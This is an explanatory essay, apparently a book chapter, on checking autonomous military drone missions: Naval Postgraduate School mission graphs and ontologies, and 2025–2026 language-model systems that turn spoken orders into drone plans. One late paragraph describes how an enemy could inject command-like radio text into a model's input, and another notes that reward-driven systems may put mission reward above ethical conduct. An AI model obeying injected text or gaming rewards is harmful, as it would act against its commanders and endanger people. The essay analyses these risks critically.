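The school's first vehicle, a six-foot unmanned submarine called Phoenix, had a top level written in Prolog, a logic programming language. Programmers gave it rules, facts and goals, and it carried out the mission while proving it could meet the goals. All its missions in the water succeeded, but nobody could prove in general that a set of rules would produce the intended mission. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) report in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that a simpler kind of logic was enough for every mission the team planned. For a larger vehicle called Aries, the team used a state machine and checked the missions by going through every possible outcome.

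The objection to rules is strongest when they apply to an unlimited number of things. Engineers could exhaustively check a set of rules too if it covered only a fixed list of goals and vehicles, though an officer would probably find it harder to follow.

### A sailor overboard in eight goals

The group writes its missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which uses XML, a standard text format for structured data. A mission is a list of goals. Each goal has a title, usually one of 12 kinds of task, such as Search, Patrol or Attack. It also specifies which goal comes next for each of three outcomes.

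The outcomes are success, failure and exception. An exception means that the robot is about to violate a constraint or has met an unexpected problem. One example of a constraint from the group requires an underwater vehicle to stay 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, also lists no-fly zones, time limits and permissions. The group added the third outcome because a violation often calls for a different response from an ordinary failure. A robot that finds nothing in one area may search the next, but one drifting into a shipping lane should probably leave.

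*SailorOverboard.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) encodes the simplest of the four missions in the 2020 report. In this mission, a ship launches a drone to help find a sailor who has fallen into the sea.

| Goal | Task | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | launch | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | fly to the sailor's best known position | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | search for the sailor | 4 | 5 | 5 |
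| 4 | track the sailor until safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | go to the pickup point | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | stop and prepare for pickup | end | end | end |
| 7 | stop and put out a recovery beacon | end | end | end |
| 8 | stop and await orders | end | end | end |

The ship is close by, so its crew can order the drone away if it interferes with the rescue, or fly it manually. They can also talk to the sailor through the drone's loudspeaker.

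An officer might question the table's fourth row, in which the drone goes to the pickup point instead of searching again if it loses the sailor while tracking. An earlier diagram in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) includes the event "Lost Sailor Contact", but the mission file has no separate branch for it. A branch from goal 4 back to goal 3 would have made a loop, which the group's earlier rules barred.

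### Thirty transitions, 59,049 runs

The sailor mission has five working goals and therefore 15 transitions. Following them from launch to an end state gives 29 different runs, few enough for an officer to try them all in an afternoon. Larger missions soon have too many runs for that, but the number of transitions grows slowly:

```
next goal = f(current goal, outcome)

transitions to inspect:    3 x n     (n = 10 gives 30)
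runs of n outcomes:        up to 3^n (n = 10 gives 59,049)
```

A mission reaches the upper figure only if no outcome ends it early.

A reader can check whether each of the 30 transitions makes sense on its own, because the next goal depends only on the current goal and how it ended. Nested conditions can't be checked separately like this, because an exception at the end of a rule can change the result for many combinations of the conditions before it. With ten yes-or-no conditions, a reader would have to check 1,024 rows of a truth table.

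The graph is flat partly because other software handles the nested conditions. If a goal has the constraint "do not fire into a building unless the enemy is using it, unless civilians are inside", the graph shows a single branch labelled "exception", and that software has to work out when the branch applies. The strategic level also does not record how it reached a goal. If the drone should respond differently the third time it loses the sailor, the planner has to add separate goals for the second and third searches.

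Brutzman's group needed only 14 lines of Prolog to write a program that runs such a graph, and another 28 to encode a five-goal search mission. The program announces each goal, and a person types whether the goal succeeded, failed or met a constraint. In 2020 the group had a simple Lisp routine for running all possible sequences of choices, but had not yet automated this for all its missions.

The group wanted strategic-level missions to be small enough for a person to test every run. At first, it also barred loops at that level to guarantee that every mission would end. A mission of ten goals without loops ends after at most ten outcomes, but even one loop makes the number of possible runs unlimited, and a run may never end. The group always allowed loops at the tactical level, where a search may have to cover the same kind of ground many times. If the search takes too long, the tactical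 level reports failure and the strategic level continues as planned.

### Pirates and a merchant ship

The group dropped its rule against loops with its first lethal mission, in which an armed drone protects a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The drone may have to follow the ship for hours, repeating the same few tasks until something changes. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) allows loops as long as time limits ensure that the mission ends.

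A time limit on each goal does not ensure that the mission ends. In the pirate mission, the drone can cycle through five tracking goals while it waits for new orders. Four of them have a limit of 100 minutes, but the clock restarts each time the drone returns to the goal. The planner therefore has to limit the number of rounds or the total time. In 2020 the group listed suitable conditions for stopping, including low power, damage and an order from a human, but left writing them precisely in AVCL for later.

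Brutzman (2019), in *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml*, sets out the mission in 49 goals. The main groups are:

| Goals | Task | Contact with the human commander |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | launch, fly to the area and find the merchant ship | the drone asks for guidance if it cannot find the ship |
| 14 | track the ship | it reports and checks for new orders |
| 31 | confirm what the drone is authorised to do | it contacts the commander |
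| 32 | photograph and classify all nearby vessels | **the commander must approve the classifications** |
| 33–34 | warn the pirates and inform the merchant crew | it contacts the commander before the warnings |
| 35 | watch the pirates' response | it reports |
| 36–37 | check for new orders and perhaps fire a warning shot | it checks for an update |
| 40–41 | attack the boats in order of priority | it reports afterwards |
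| 99 | go to the pickup point | none |

The drone goes back to tracking if the commander rejects the classifications or if the pirates retreat after the warnings. If the pirates attack instead, it counterattacks.

Because the plan is a graph, a reader can prove that a drone following it can't shoot until a commander has approved its classifications. If the approval goal's success branch is removed, no path from launch leads to the warning shot or the attack. No finite set of simulated missions could prove the same about a trained network.

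The graph does not require a new approval before each attack. If the pirates keep fighting after the first attack, the drone reports, checks for new orders and watches their response. It can then attack again without returning to goal 32, so a fishing boat that arrived in the meantime would not have been classified. The 2020 report also says that the commander must order lethal force before the drone uses it, but the last approval the file requires concerns what the vessels are. The order to shoot may belong in goal 31, where the drone confirms its authority. In that case, the commander would have given the order before the pirates were warned.

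The plan also includes a goal, number 43, that lets people watching the attack interrupt it, but no transition leads to that goal or to the goals for low fuel. An exception elsewhere could still send the drone home, so these gaps need not strand it. But anyone who read the list of goals without tracing the transitions would mistake goal 43 for a working override.

Nineteen of the 46 working goals have no branch for failure. This may be deliberate, since Brutzman and colleagues explained in 2022 that after most failures the robot stays on the same goal and keeps trying. Retrying works less well when the goal is to answer a question. During the counterattack, the drone checks whether the pirates are retreating and then whether they are attacking. If their boat is drifting with a wrecked engine, both answers are no, and the file gives no next goal after the second "no".

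### A warning shot coded as an attack

The title and description of a goal, which an officer reads, can differ from its task, which comes from the fixed vocabulary. Goal 37 is titled "Fire Warning Shot", but its task is `Attack`, which *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) defines as offensive action to close with an enemy and destroy it. A robot that acted on the task and ignored the title would try to sink the boats.

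In a milder case, the sailor mission's goal "Search for Sailor" contains the task `MarkTarget`, with a dye marker, although the vocabulary has a task called `Search`. In 2020 Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged some awkwardness in the vocabulary. `MonitorTransmissions`, for instance, does not distinguish sending from receiving, and the pirate file uses it to contact the commander, contact the pirates and watch whether they retreat.

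The mission files also have problems with numbers. In different goals of the pirate mission, vehicle number 102 refers to a lifeboat, the merchant ship and the ship that will pick up the drone. On the *Vincennes*, the number 4474 similarly referred to two aircraft, though at different times. Both mission files give the operating area's longitude as 121.506. A comment beside it places the area at Monterey, but western longitudes are normally negative, so without a minus sign the position is in the Yellow Sea, off China.

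These files are working examples that still contain to-do notes, and no drone has to fly them as they stand. Their mistakes matter because a program that checks the format will miss them, accepting 121.506 as a longitude and `Attack` as a task. Catching them takes validation rather than verification: someone who knows the mission's purpose has to compare the title with the task and the coordinates with a chart.

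### The Mission Execution Ontology

The group built the Mission Execution Ontology to check more than the format. It is a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, with rules about how they relate. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a constraint on the whole mission applies to each of its goals. A log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows software checking the format of the sailor mission, converting it into statements for the ontology, and reporting that goals 6, 7 and 8 have no successors.

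The ontology also describes the vehicle. `canExecute` links a vehicle to a goal it can complete, and `canIdentify` links it to a constraint whose violation it can recognise in advance. According to the 2022 paper, the ontology can show that the chosen vehicles are capable of a mission's goals, that at least some runs might achieve them, and that no vehicle breaks a constraint in any run.

The last of these sounds like a proof of lawful behaviour. In outline, the argument is:

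```
IF   the vehicle recognises every violation before it happens
AND  it then abandons the goal
AND  the goal it turns to is safe
THEN no run of the mission violates a constraint
```

The proof shows that the last line follows from the first three. Planners supply the first line when they enter `canIdentify` for a vehicle, presumably after testing it. Suppose a vehicle recognises 99 per cent of imminent violations and encounters 50 of them on a long mission. If its errors are independent, it has about a 39 per cent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even though the proof is correct.

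A vehicle may take on a mission only if it can complete all the goals and recognise all the constraints. According to Brutzman's 2020 slides, the ontology's logic cannot express either requirement. A query or an ordinary program could do the check by listing every goal the vehicle cannot complete and rejecting the mission if the list is not empty.

### Missing facts in open-world logic

That check depends on how the software treats missing facts. If nobody has recorded whether a drone can recognise a hospital, a cautious program should treat it as unable to. The group wrote the ontology in OWL, a language designed for the web, where no single site holds all the facts. OWL therefore makes an open-world assumption: it treats a statement nobody has entered as unknown rather than false.

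This can lead an OWL reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from an ontology, to infer that a safety requirement has been met when the plan does not show that it has. Suppose the ontology requires every armed mission to have an approving officer, and the planner forgets to name one. A database check would report the omission. The reasoner would instead infer that the mission has an unnamed approving officer, and it would find no contradiction.

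OWL also allows different names to refer to the same thing. If a planner enters two starting goals where the rules allow one, the reasoner may infer that they are one goal with two names. In 2022 Brutzman and colleagues reported both problems and were looking at SHACL, a language for checking whether the data entered meet a set of requirements.

The ontology is supposed to catch mistakes like the pirate mission's unreachable override goal. But an open-world reasoner can't conclude that the goal is unreachable, because a transition missing from the file may still exist. A plain graph search treats the file as complete and finds the gap immediately. The missing failure branches would pass either way, because the ontology allows each outcome at most one next goal, so having none is allowed.

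### Conditions left outside the model

The main limit, which the 2022 paper acknowledges, is that the model has branches for success, failure and imminent violation but does not include the conditions for choosing among them. Those conditions are in text and diagrams for developers and commanders, and the paper assumes that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to apply them. It also assumes that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities.

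In another mission in the 2020 report, an enemy hides a transmitter on a hospital ship so that the ship gives off a warship's signals. In one version, a swarm of robots detects the signals and attacks immediately, which would be a war crime. In the other, the robots first compare the signals with other evidence and need a human's permission to shoot. They do not get permission, so they report the threat and look for the real enemy.

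The second version is plainly better, but it adds both evidence and a human, so the comparison doesn't show which of them saved the ship. The graph can guarantee only that the robots ask the commander. If they report only "warship", he is in much the same position as Captain Rogers when his screen showed an F-14.

The graph also contains little of the commander's intent. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* says that robots far from their commander must comply with that intent for as long as they operate. In the pirate mission, the purpose of protecting the merchant ship appears in descriptions that aren't tested in any transition. When the drone runs low on ammunition, it reaches a goal that poses a choice between holding some back and fighting to the finish. The choice depends on how much the commander values the drone, the ship and any later tasks the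 drone may have, and the file doesn't contain those values. A planner could enter a choice before launch, or the drone could request one by radio if the radio still worked.

A fixed plan also handles surprises badly. Operators of Sentry, a deep-sea research vehicle, must specify its missions by hand. Its control software has been reliable within its scope, but it follows predetermined steps, so it cannot adapt when its surroundings or its own capabilities change. The branches in the Naval Postgraduate School's plans help only with surprises that someone listed in advance. For any other surprise, the robot can declare an exception and go home, which is safe for a search drone but may leave a merchant crew without protection.

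### Tests at sea and in simulation

Phoenix and Aries both carried out missions in Monterey Bay, and Aries could branch after success or failure. Neither had ethical constraints or the third outcome, which the group added later. The sea trials are good evidence that the three levels can control a real vehicle, but they did not test whether a robot recognises an imminent violation.

The group's AUV Workbench models how vehicles move and lets users rehearse AVCL missions before a launch. The group also ran its search mission in COMBATXXI, a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use for studies. When people entered the outcomes, the mission followed the expected sequence of goals, which supports the claim that different software can run the same graph. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman's undated summary of the project, describes field experiments as the next step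 after tests and simulation.

In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues recommended that robots qualify for missions in stages, as sailors do. A robot would start with lifesaving tasks close to its commander, then do them at a distance, then work for long periods with lethal force available, and finally operate against an enemy who uses jamming and deception. This would at least test `canIdentify` under increasingly difficult conditions. A robot would presumably have to qualify again after a sensor upgrade.

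### Model checking of agent programs

Other researchers verify the program that makes a robot's decisions instead of a fixed mission plan. In model checking, software explores every state that a model of the system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the software returns a run that breaks it. For the pirate mission, two properties might be:

```
1. no attack happens before the first approval
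2. a new approval comes before every attack
```

The mission satisfies the first property but violates the second. A model checker would return a counterexample in which the drone attacks, watches the pirates and attacks again.

Researchers have also applied the method to agent programs, which choose among plans using explicit beliefs and goals. A typical property to check is that the agent never chooses an action that it believes will endanger civilians. An agent program is more flexible than a mission graph because it can respond to combinations of events for which nobody drew a branch. It is also harder to check, because 20 independent yes-or-no beliefs have 1,048,576 combinations. An officer can't follow that search by hand, and so has to trust the model checker and understand the property it tested.

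In their own comparison, Brutzman and colleagues considered a logic-based system by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia that can reason about uncertain effects and competing ethical priorities, but they thought its detail might make it hard for commanders to understand. They were more critical of systems that learn from numerical rewards, because a large reward for completing the mission might outweigh the reward for behaving ethically.

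A proof about an agent's beliefs has the same gap as one that relies on `canIdentify`. An agent that mistakes a fishing boat for a pirate boat can attack it without choosing an action that it believes will endanger civilians.

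## Language models that turn orders into drone tasks, 2025 and 2026

The Naval Postgraduate School's method requires a person to break a mission into goals and pick each task from a fixed vocabulary before a robot can start. Large language models can now do much of that work from a single spoken sentence. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that would do this work for groups of drones and robot boats.

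### "Can you check?"

Such a system usually works in five steps. Speech recognition turns the order into text, unless the operator typed it. A language model reads the text along with a map and a list of actions the vehicles can perform, then writes a structured plan or code. A checker rejects plans the vehicles cannot carry out, and the vehicles' ordinary control software executes the plans that pass.

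Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, describe a system of this kind, built at the University of Pennsylvania with the US Army Research Laboratory. It controls a small wheeled robot that can work with a drone. In one test the operator asked about a bridge, and the language model, GPT-4o, produced a list of things to look for and a short plan:

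```
order:     "I heard the bridge was blocked. Can you check?"
look for:  bridge, car, truck, bicycle, pedestrian,
           construction cone, debris, barrier
plan:      goto(road_5), map_region(bridge_1)
```

The operator mentioned only the bridge. The model added seven things that might block it, and these served as proxies because no sensor measures whether a bridge is blocked. The robot drove to the bridge, found a cone, a car and some people, and reported that the way was "likely blocked".

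Older systems needed a programmer to choose such proxies in advance. Holder recommended in 2017 that any background a robot needed be turned into explicit rules, and these proxies are that kind of background. A language model can supply them within seconds for an order nobody anticipated. Lawyers and engineers could once have argued over the choice of proxies for months, but the model now makes it between receiving the order and producing the plan, and the operator may never look at the list.

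Systems that turned speech or text into drone tasks existed before 2025. The survey *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) lists several, including LEVIOSA, which used Gemini or GPT-4o to turn typed or spoken requests into waypoints. In *Team Players*, Strachan describes an Army research interface that used statistical classifiers to work out what soldiers wanted from a robot. Those classifiers predate models with the general knowledge that let GPT-4o connect a blocked bridge with construction cones.

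### Seven missions in ordinary language

Cladera and colleagues tried seven missions. The wheeled robot did the first five alone, with an imperfect map made from satellite images. The last two were demonstrations with the drone, in which the operator kept sending new instructions.

| Mission | Result |
|---|---|
| check reported activity near some red houses | 1 success in 3 |
| inspect the black vehicle at the end of the driveway | 2 in 2 |
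| check whether the bridge is blocked | 4 in 4 |
| report any activity near the gate | 1 in 1 |
| find the parking lot 30 metres east of the bridge | 1 in 1 |
| check reported construction on the eastern roads | demonstration, 21 operator messages |
| search for people | demonstration, 19 operator messages |

The robot completed nine of its eleven solo runs, and neither failure came from misinterpreting the order. In one, blowing leaves disrupted the laser sensor that tracked the robot's position. In the other, the robot lost its radio link to the remote server that ran the language model.

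The order in the driveway mission deliberately gave the wrong location for the black vehicle, which was at the beginning of the driveway. The planner detected the discrepancy and found the car. A system that followed the stated location literally would have inspected an empty patch of road. However, the same flexibility could lead the planner to choose the wrong car if the operator had meant a second black vehicle that was missing from the map.

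A further experiment measured how much the drone's map helped. The operator told the team to "triage" a chemical spill about 100 metres away, without mentioning barrels or casualties. The robot and drone succeeded in five of six attempts. The robot alone succeeded every time with a complete map and never without one. The model could work out that a chemical spill involves barrels, but it explored unknown ground badly.

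Perception errors also limited the system. In the search for people, the robot correctly identified five, reported one who was not there, and missed another who was in view. That is a respectable result for a search, but if a weapon used the same labels to decide where to fire, no human would check the false detection first.

The checker in this system tests whether a plan has the right format and whether the robot can physically follow it. It would reject a route to a road that is not on the map and send the reason to the language model. It cannot test whether mapping the bridge answers the operator's question. None of the seven missions contained an exception, or an exception to an exception, so the results show little about the orders that gave programmers the most trouble on the 2003 card.

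### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, launched a prize contest for software to direct autonomous vehicles on 13 January 2026, with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should translate a commander's intent from voice, text and touch "into machine execution" and work with any vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG, wanted people to command machines "the way they already command", by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He added that people must always understand what the system is doing and why.

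One reason the military wanted language models that could task drones is that most drones need at least one trained operator each. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) points out that commanders can't spare a soldier for every drone. The Navy had run swarm events for over a decade, but one used only about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another followed choreographed movements.

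Companies had until 25 January to apply and had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection. Each round would eliminate the companies that failed it. Manson, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, reports five phases, starting with software alone. Later phases would go well beyond moving vehicles, adding "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

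The Pentagon did not publish a list of entrants. Most of what is known comes from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people and on documents it had seen.

| Company | Reported part in the contest |
|---|---|
| Applied Intuition, with OpenAI | selected; OpenAI's technology only for "mission control" |
| SpaceX and xAI | selected; expected to work on the entire project |
| Google | selected; withdrew on 11 February |
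| Anthropic | submitted a proposal |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that two companies selected for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest had partnered with OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that both bids used OpenAI's open-source technology. Google withdrew from the contest after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic bid while arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

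On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), based on the official release, names no company and does not mention language models. The Pentagon promised to publish the results when the challenge ends. Until then, outsiders have no figures on how often any entrant's software translates an order correctly.

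Demonstrations in this area are also easy to misread. Five days before the launch, the Pentagon filmed one drone leading three others in a strike on simulated tanks. The narrator said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, 2026).

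### Can a language model only translate?

Some defence officials were worried about putting chatbots into weapons and told Manson that generative AI should translate orders but not control the drones' behaviour. In the Applied Intuition bid, OpenAI's technology would likewise convert commanders' instructions into digital ones and have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets. No similar restriction is known for SpaceX and xAI. Their work on the entire project could still leave the flying to conventional software, but DIU's announcement set no limit on generative AI's role.

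At least one bid confined a language model to translation. This limit is useful because a model that only writes plans can't override a separate program that controls the trigger. But translating an order can involve deciding what the drones will do, so the limit restricts the model less than it seems to.

DIU's guidance to companies, quoted by Breaking Defense, includes a sample order for vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking". It ends with an exception: "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To turn this into something a machine can check, a translator could use temporal logic, a formal language for what must be true over time. Three of its expressions are enough here:

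```
always p        p is true at every moment
p until q       q happens at some point, and p is true until then
p unless q      the same, except that q may never happen
```

The duty to hold position then has at least three plausible translations:

```
A:  hold until threat_crosses
B:  hold unless threat_crosses
C:  always (if no threat is across the line, hold)
```

| What happens during the night | A | B | C |
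|---|---|---|---|
| No threat comes, and the drones hold until morning | **broken** | kept | kept |
| A threat crosses at 0200 and leaves at 0220; the drones go after it and never return | kept | kept | **broken** |
| A threat crosses at 0200, and the drones do nothing | kept | kept | kept |

Translation A is a simple mistake because it counts a quiet night as a violation. B and C are both reasonable, but they differ on whether the duty to hold resumes after the threat has gone.

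In the last row, which matters most, all three translations let the drones ignore the threat, because the order lifts the duty to hold without replacing it with another. A soldier would probably assume he should do something, and might know from the rest of the order whether to report, follow or shoot. If the language model fills the gap with "attack", the decision to use force is made during translation.

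Nested exceptions cause worse errors in temporal logic than in the truth tables for the 2003 card, because an event at one moment can excuse conduct at another. Suppose an officer orders, "Hold unless a vehicle crosses the line, unless it's an ambulance." He probably means the first formula below. A translator that attaches the last exception to the whole order, and treats "unless" as "or", gets the second:

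```
1:  hold unless (vehicle_crosses and not ambulance)
2:  (hold unless vehicle_crosses) or (an ambulance crosses at some time)
```

Under the second formula, drones that wander off at 2200 have obeyed the order if an ambulance crosses at 0400.

References to earlier instructions can also be ambiguous. Suppose the officer has ordered the drones to hold position unless a truck crosses the line, then adds, "Cancel that if the battery drops below 30 per cent." The word "that" could mean the hold or the exception. If the batteries run low, cancelling the hold lets the drones leave, while cancelling the exception keeps them in place even when a truck crosses the line. Temporal logic has no pronouns, so the model must choose one meaning when it translates the order.

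Researchers have worked on this kind of translation for several years. Cladera and colleagues cite Lang2LTL, a 2023 system that turns commands into temporal logic, and another system from that year that uses language models to both translate and check. Using the same model for both jobs is convenient, but a model that misreads an order while translating it may well make the same error while checking. A conventional program can reliably check whether a plan satisfies a formula, but it can't determine whether the officer would have chosen B or C.

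### Sixteen people describe 203 flights

A drone may misinterpret an instruction that a person would find clear. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, measured this with OpenFly, a set of simulated drone flights. The navigator, the model that flies the drone, was trained on long instructions that closely followed each route. One instruction was to turn right and go straight for 30 metres to a grey rectangular building with a flat roof. The human-style version was "Fly toward the building ahead."

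Sixteen people wrote natural instructions for 203 flights. The researchers also had a language model shorten the original instructions in a similar style. They kept the routes, starting conditions and navigator the same, and counted a flight as a success if the drone ended within 20 metres of the target.

| Instruction | Successes out of 203 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| detailed original | 63 | 31.03% |
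| original shortened by a language model | 31 | 15.27% |
| written by a person | 23 | 11.33% |
| shortened, then translated by TGIT | 77 | 37.93% |
| written by a person, then translated by TGIT | 66 | 32.51% |

TGIT, the team's translator, is a fairly small language model that uses the drone's camera images to rewrite a short instruction before the navigator receives it. To train it, the team collected 100 cases in which the navigator succeeded with the detailed instruction and failed with the short one. The navigator could evidently fly these routes, so the failures came from the wording. The translator generated three rewrites for each case, the navigator flew each one in simulation, and the team trained the translator to prefer the rewrites that led to better flights. The team did this in five rounds of 20 cases each.

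Choosing the right flights to train on made a large difference. Translators trained on randomly chosen flights scored below 19 per cent. Prompting a model to rewrite the short instructions gave 19.70 per cent, and training it to imitate the originals gave 29.55 per cent.

The fall from 63 successes to 23 is much too large to be chance. TGIT's lead over the detailed originals, 77 to 63, is less certain because there were only 203 flights. The table also covers the simulated scene that the training cases came from. In scenes new to the navigator, TGIT raised success with shortened instructions from 4.95 to 20.79 per cent. A translator can only help a drone use skills it already has, and with a different navigator, AirVLN, no method succeeded even once in new scenes.

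Some of the short instructions probably left out information that nobody could recover. If there are three buildings ahead, even a good pilot has to guess which one is meant. But the translator nearly tripled the success rate on human-written instructions using only the words and the camera images, so these contained much of what the navigator needed.

TGIT learned to produce whatever wording made this particular navigator fly well, and Chen and colleagues note that close paraphrases can lead to different flights. The most effective instruction may therefore not be the most accurate description of what the commander wants. An officer who read and approved the translated text would be approving its ordinary English meaning, which is only a rough guide to what the drone will do. Better English would not solve this grounding problem. Even with the best translations, the drone missed its target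 on more than six flights in ten.

### The same order in different words

Current general-purpose models handle text far better than OpenFly's navigator does, but they may also be sensitive to wording. Strachan points out that language models tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions, so a small difference in phrasing could change the task a drone receives.

Strachan gives no measurements, so it is unclear how often this would happen with military orders. Still, if a tester tries only one wording of each order, a good score shows only that the software can translate those wordings.

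Soldiers won't all phrase an order the way a tester did. One might tell the drones to hold unless something crosses Line Bravo, while another, tired and shouting over an engine, might tell them to stay put but watch the line. Voice input adds its own errors, and Breaking Defense judged it probably the hardest part of the Orchestrator project.

A tester could write each order in 20 ways that mean the same thing and check that the software produces equivalent plans. If the plans are in a formal language, a program can compare them. The tester would also need pairs of orders that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "hold until they cross" and "hold after they cross", and check that the plans differ. Otherwise, software that ignored half the sentence could pass. Consistency alone doesn't show that the plans are correct, since a model could turn all 20 versions into the same wrong plan.

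### Freestone's case against natural language

Freestone thinks the weak point in all these systems is natural language. Freestone defines communication as an attempt to control another's behaviour without force. Bees that share a hive have little reason to mislead each other, so their signals are reliable, whereas a threatened cat makes itself look bigger than it is. Human language developed among people who both cooperated and competed, and Freestone argues that it stayed ambiguous partly because ambiguity was useful. Programming languages don't have this history, and each expression in them has one meaning, so the programmer has to supply everything the machine needs.

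The evolutionary part of the argument adds little support. Freestone accepts that ambiguity falls when people's interests align, as they mostly do within an army, and an officer has no reason to deceive his own drone. The remaining point, that English leaves a great deal out, is true however the language evolved.

Strachan quotes one of DIU's sample orders: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." The machine can't identify "that vessel" without information about what the speaker is looking at. The two instructions may also conflict. A radar 20 metres above the sea normally has a clear line of sight to anything more than about 15 centimetres above the water at 20 kilometres. A drone at that distance can't hide below the horizon, so it must move farther away or rely on being too small to detect. The order doesn't specify which instruction takes priority.

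Freestone also notes that from the 1960s, many programmers expected people to program computers in plain English one day. This failed for decades because of ambiguity and missing context, and because beginners struggled to specify a task completely. Language models can now write working programs from loose descriptions because they fill in what the user left out. Freestone sees this as the danger, since an agent has to turn a vague request into an exact command and may lose the commander's intent in the process. The Line Bravo example fits this description.

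The third part of the argument is that a language model receives data and instructions as text in the same input, while conventional software keeps them apart. For example, a drone's model might be reading radio traffic to update its map when a neighbouring platoon reports, "We need fire on the bridge now." In the formal grammars for orders and reports, that message would have a type, a sender and an addressee. A language model receives it as another sentence that resembles a command, and has to infer that it isn't an order to the drone. An enemy who can get text into the model's input can exploit this. Current models usually tell the difference because of their training, but nobody can prove that they always will, whereas a programmer can prove that a program never executes the contents of a data file.

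Freestone's description of agents is more out of date. The 2026 paper states that over the previous two years agents had come nowhere near the reliability consumers need, and that they could not resolve ambiguities in users' requests. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites measurements by the evaluation group METR. In 2023, models had an even chance of completing tasks that took human experts four minutes, and by August 2026 that had risen to more than 16 hours. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the figure at up to 27 hours for public models in November. The claim about ambiguities was too broad even in 2025, when the robot on the driveway mission detected a mistake in its orders and still found the car.

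Reliability is still a concern, though a narrower one, because an even chance of success on a long task is a low standard for a weapon. Nichols also reports that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. When commanders judge subordinates, they rely on the fact that people who can do a hard job can nearly always do the easy ones, but they can't assume this of these models.

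Contrary to Freestone, Nichols argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, test them on actual mission tasks and give them intent. Nichols has led a group of agents at home since 2023 and, having learned by trial and error how to give them intent, is confident that agents can receive it. But those agents search for underpriced computer hardware, and the worst likely result of a misunderstanding is a bad purchase. The advice to qualify agents task by task is sound and resembles the staged qualification that Brutzman and colleagues proposed for robots.

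Freestone recommends language models for low-stakes work such as summarising, and advises against them for anything that needs much trust or autonomous decision-making, even if they become as reliable as communication between people. That last step is hard to accept as it stands, because armies already use natural language for their highest-stakes orders, even though Shattuck found that officers often misread them. If a machine did as well as people, the objection would need a different reason, such as the number of machines that would share one mistake.

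### Asking, and reading the order back

Defenders of these systems usually argue that a language model can ask what an order means, as Lucan tried to do, and can restate the order for approval, as soldiers do on the radio. Earlier software could do neither usefully.

Cladera and colleagues gave their planner a `clarify` action for getting further instructions. During the construction mission, the robot described what it found, including places with no construction, and the operator redirected it 21 times in 35 minutes, or about once every 100 seconds. People had to take manual control for about a tenth of the time, mainly because of traffic and small obstacles. This approach works well for searching an office park, but replying every 100 seconds takes a good deal of the operator's attention, and an orchestrator is meant to let one person command many robots.

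A model also asks for clarification only if it detects that an order is ambiguous. Raglan and Lucan both thought the fourth order was clear, and Lucan had no reason to ask about guns he couldn't see. Similarly, a model that immediately chooses translation B of the Line Bravo order has no reason to ask about C.

Reading the order back helps only if the readback reflects the plan. A model can paraphrase the order accurately in English but produce a faulty plan, and the officer would approve the paraphrase. Generating the readback from the plan itself is safer, but an officer may still not notice what is missing, as with the back briefs that Schadd and colleagues tried.

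Asking the officer about specific cases would probably work better than showing him paraphrases. The software could translate the same order several times, in different wordings, and compare the results. If two translations differ, a program can find a situation where they give different results, such as the second row of the Line Bravo table. The software can then ask the officer, "If the threat leaves after 20 minutes, should the drones come back?" He can answer that without knowing any logic. This would miss a gap that all the translations shared, so someone would still have to ask what the drones should do when the threat arrives.

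The software has to ask its questions about an order early, while the operator can still answer. DIU's guidance, as Breaking Defense reports it, requires the software to work when the radio link is unreliable, and eventually perhaps with no link to outside computers. It must also show operators accurately when they can reach their vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". An officer who leaves an order vague, trusting that the drones can always ask about it, is making such an assumption if the enemy is jamming the radio.

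## US Directive 3000.09 and orders written in advance

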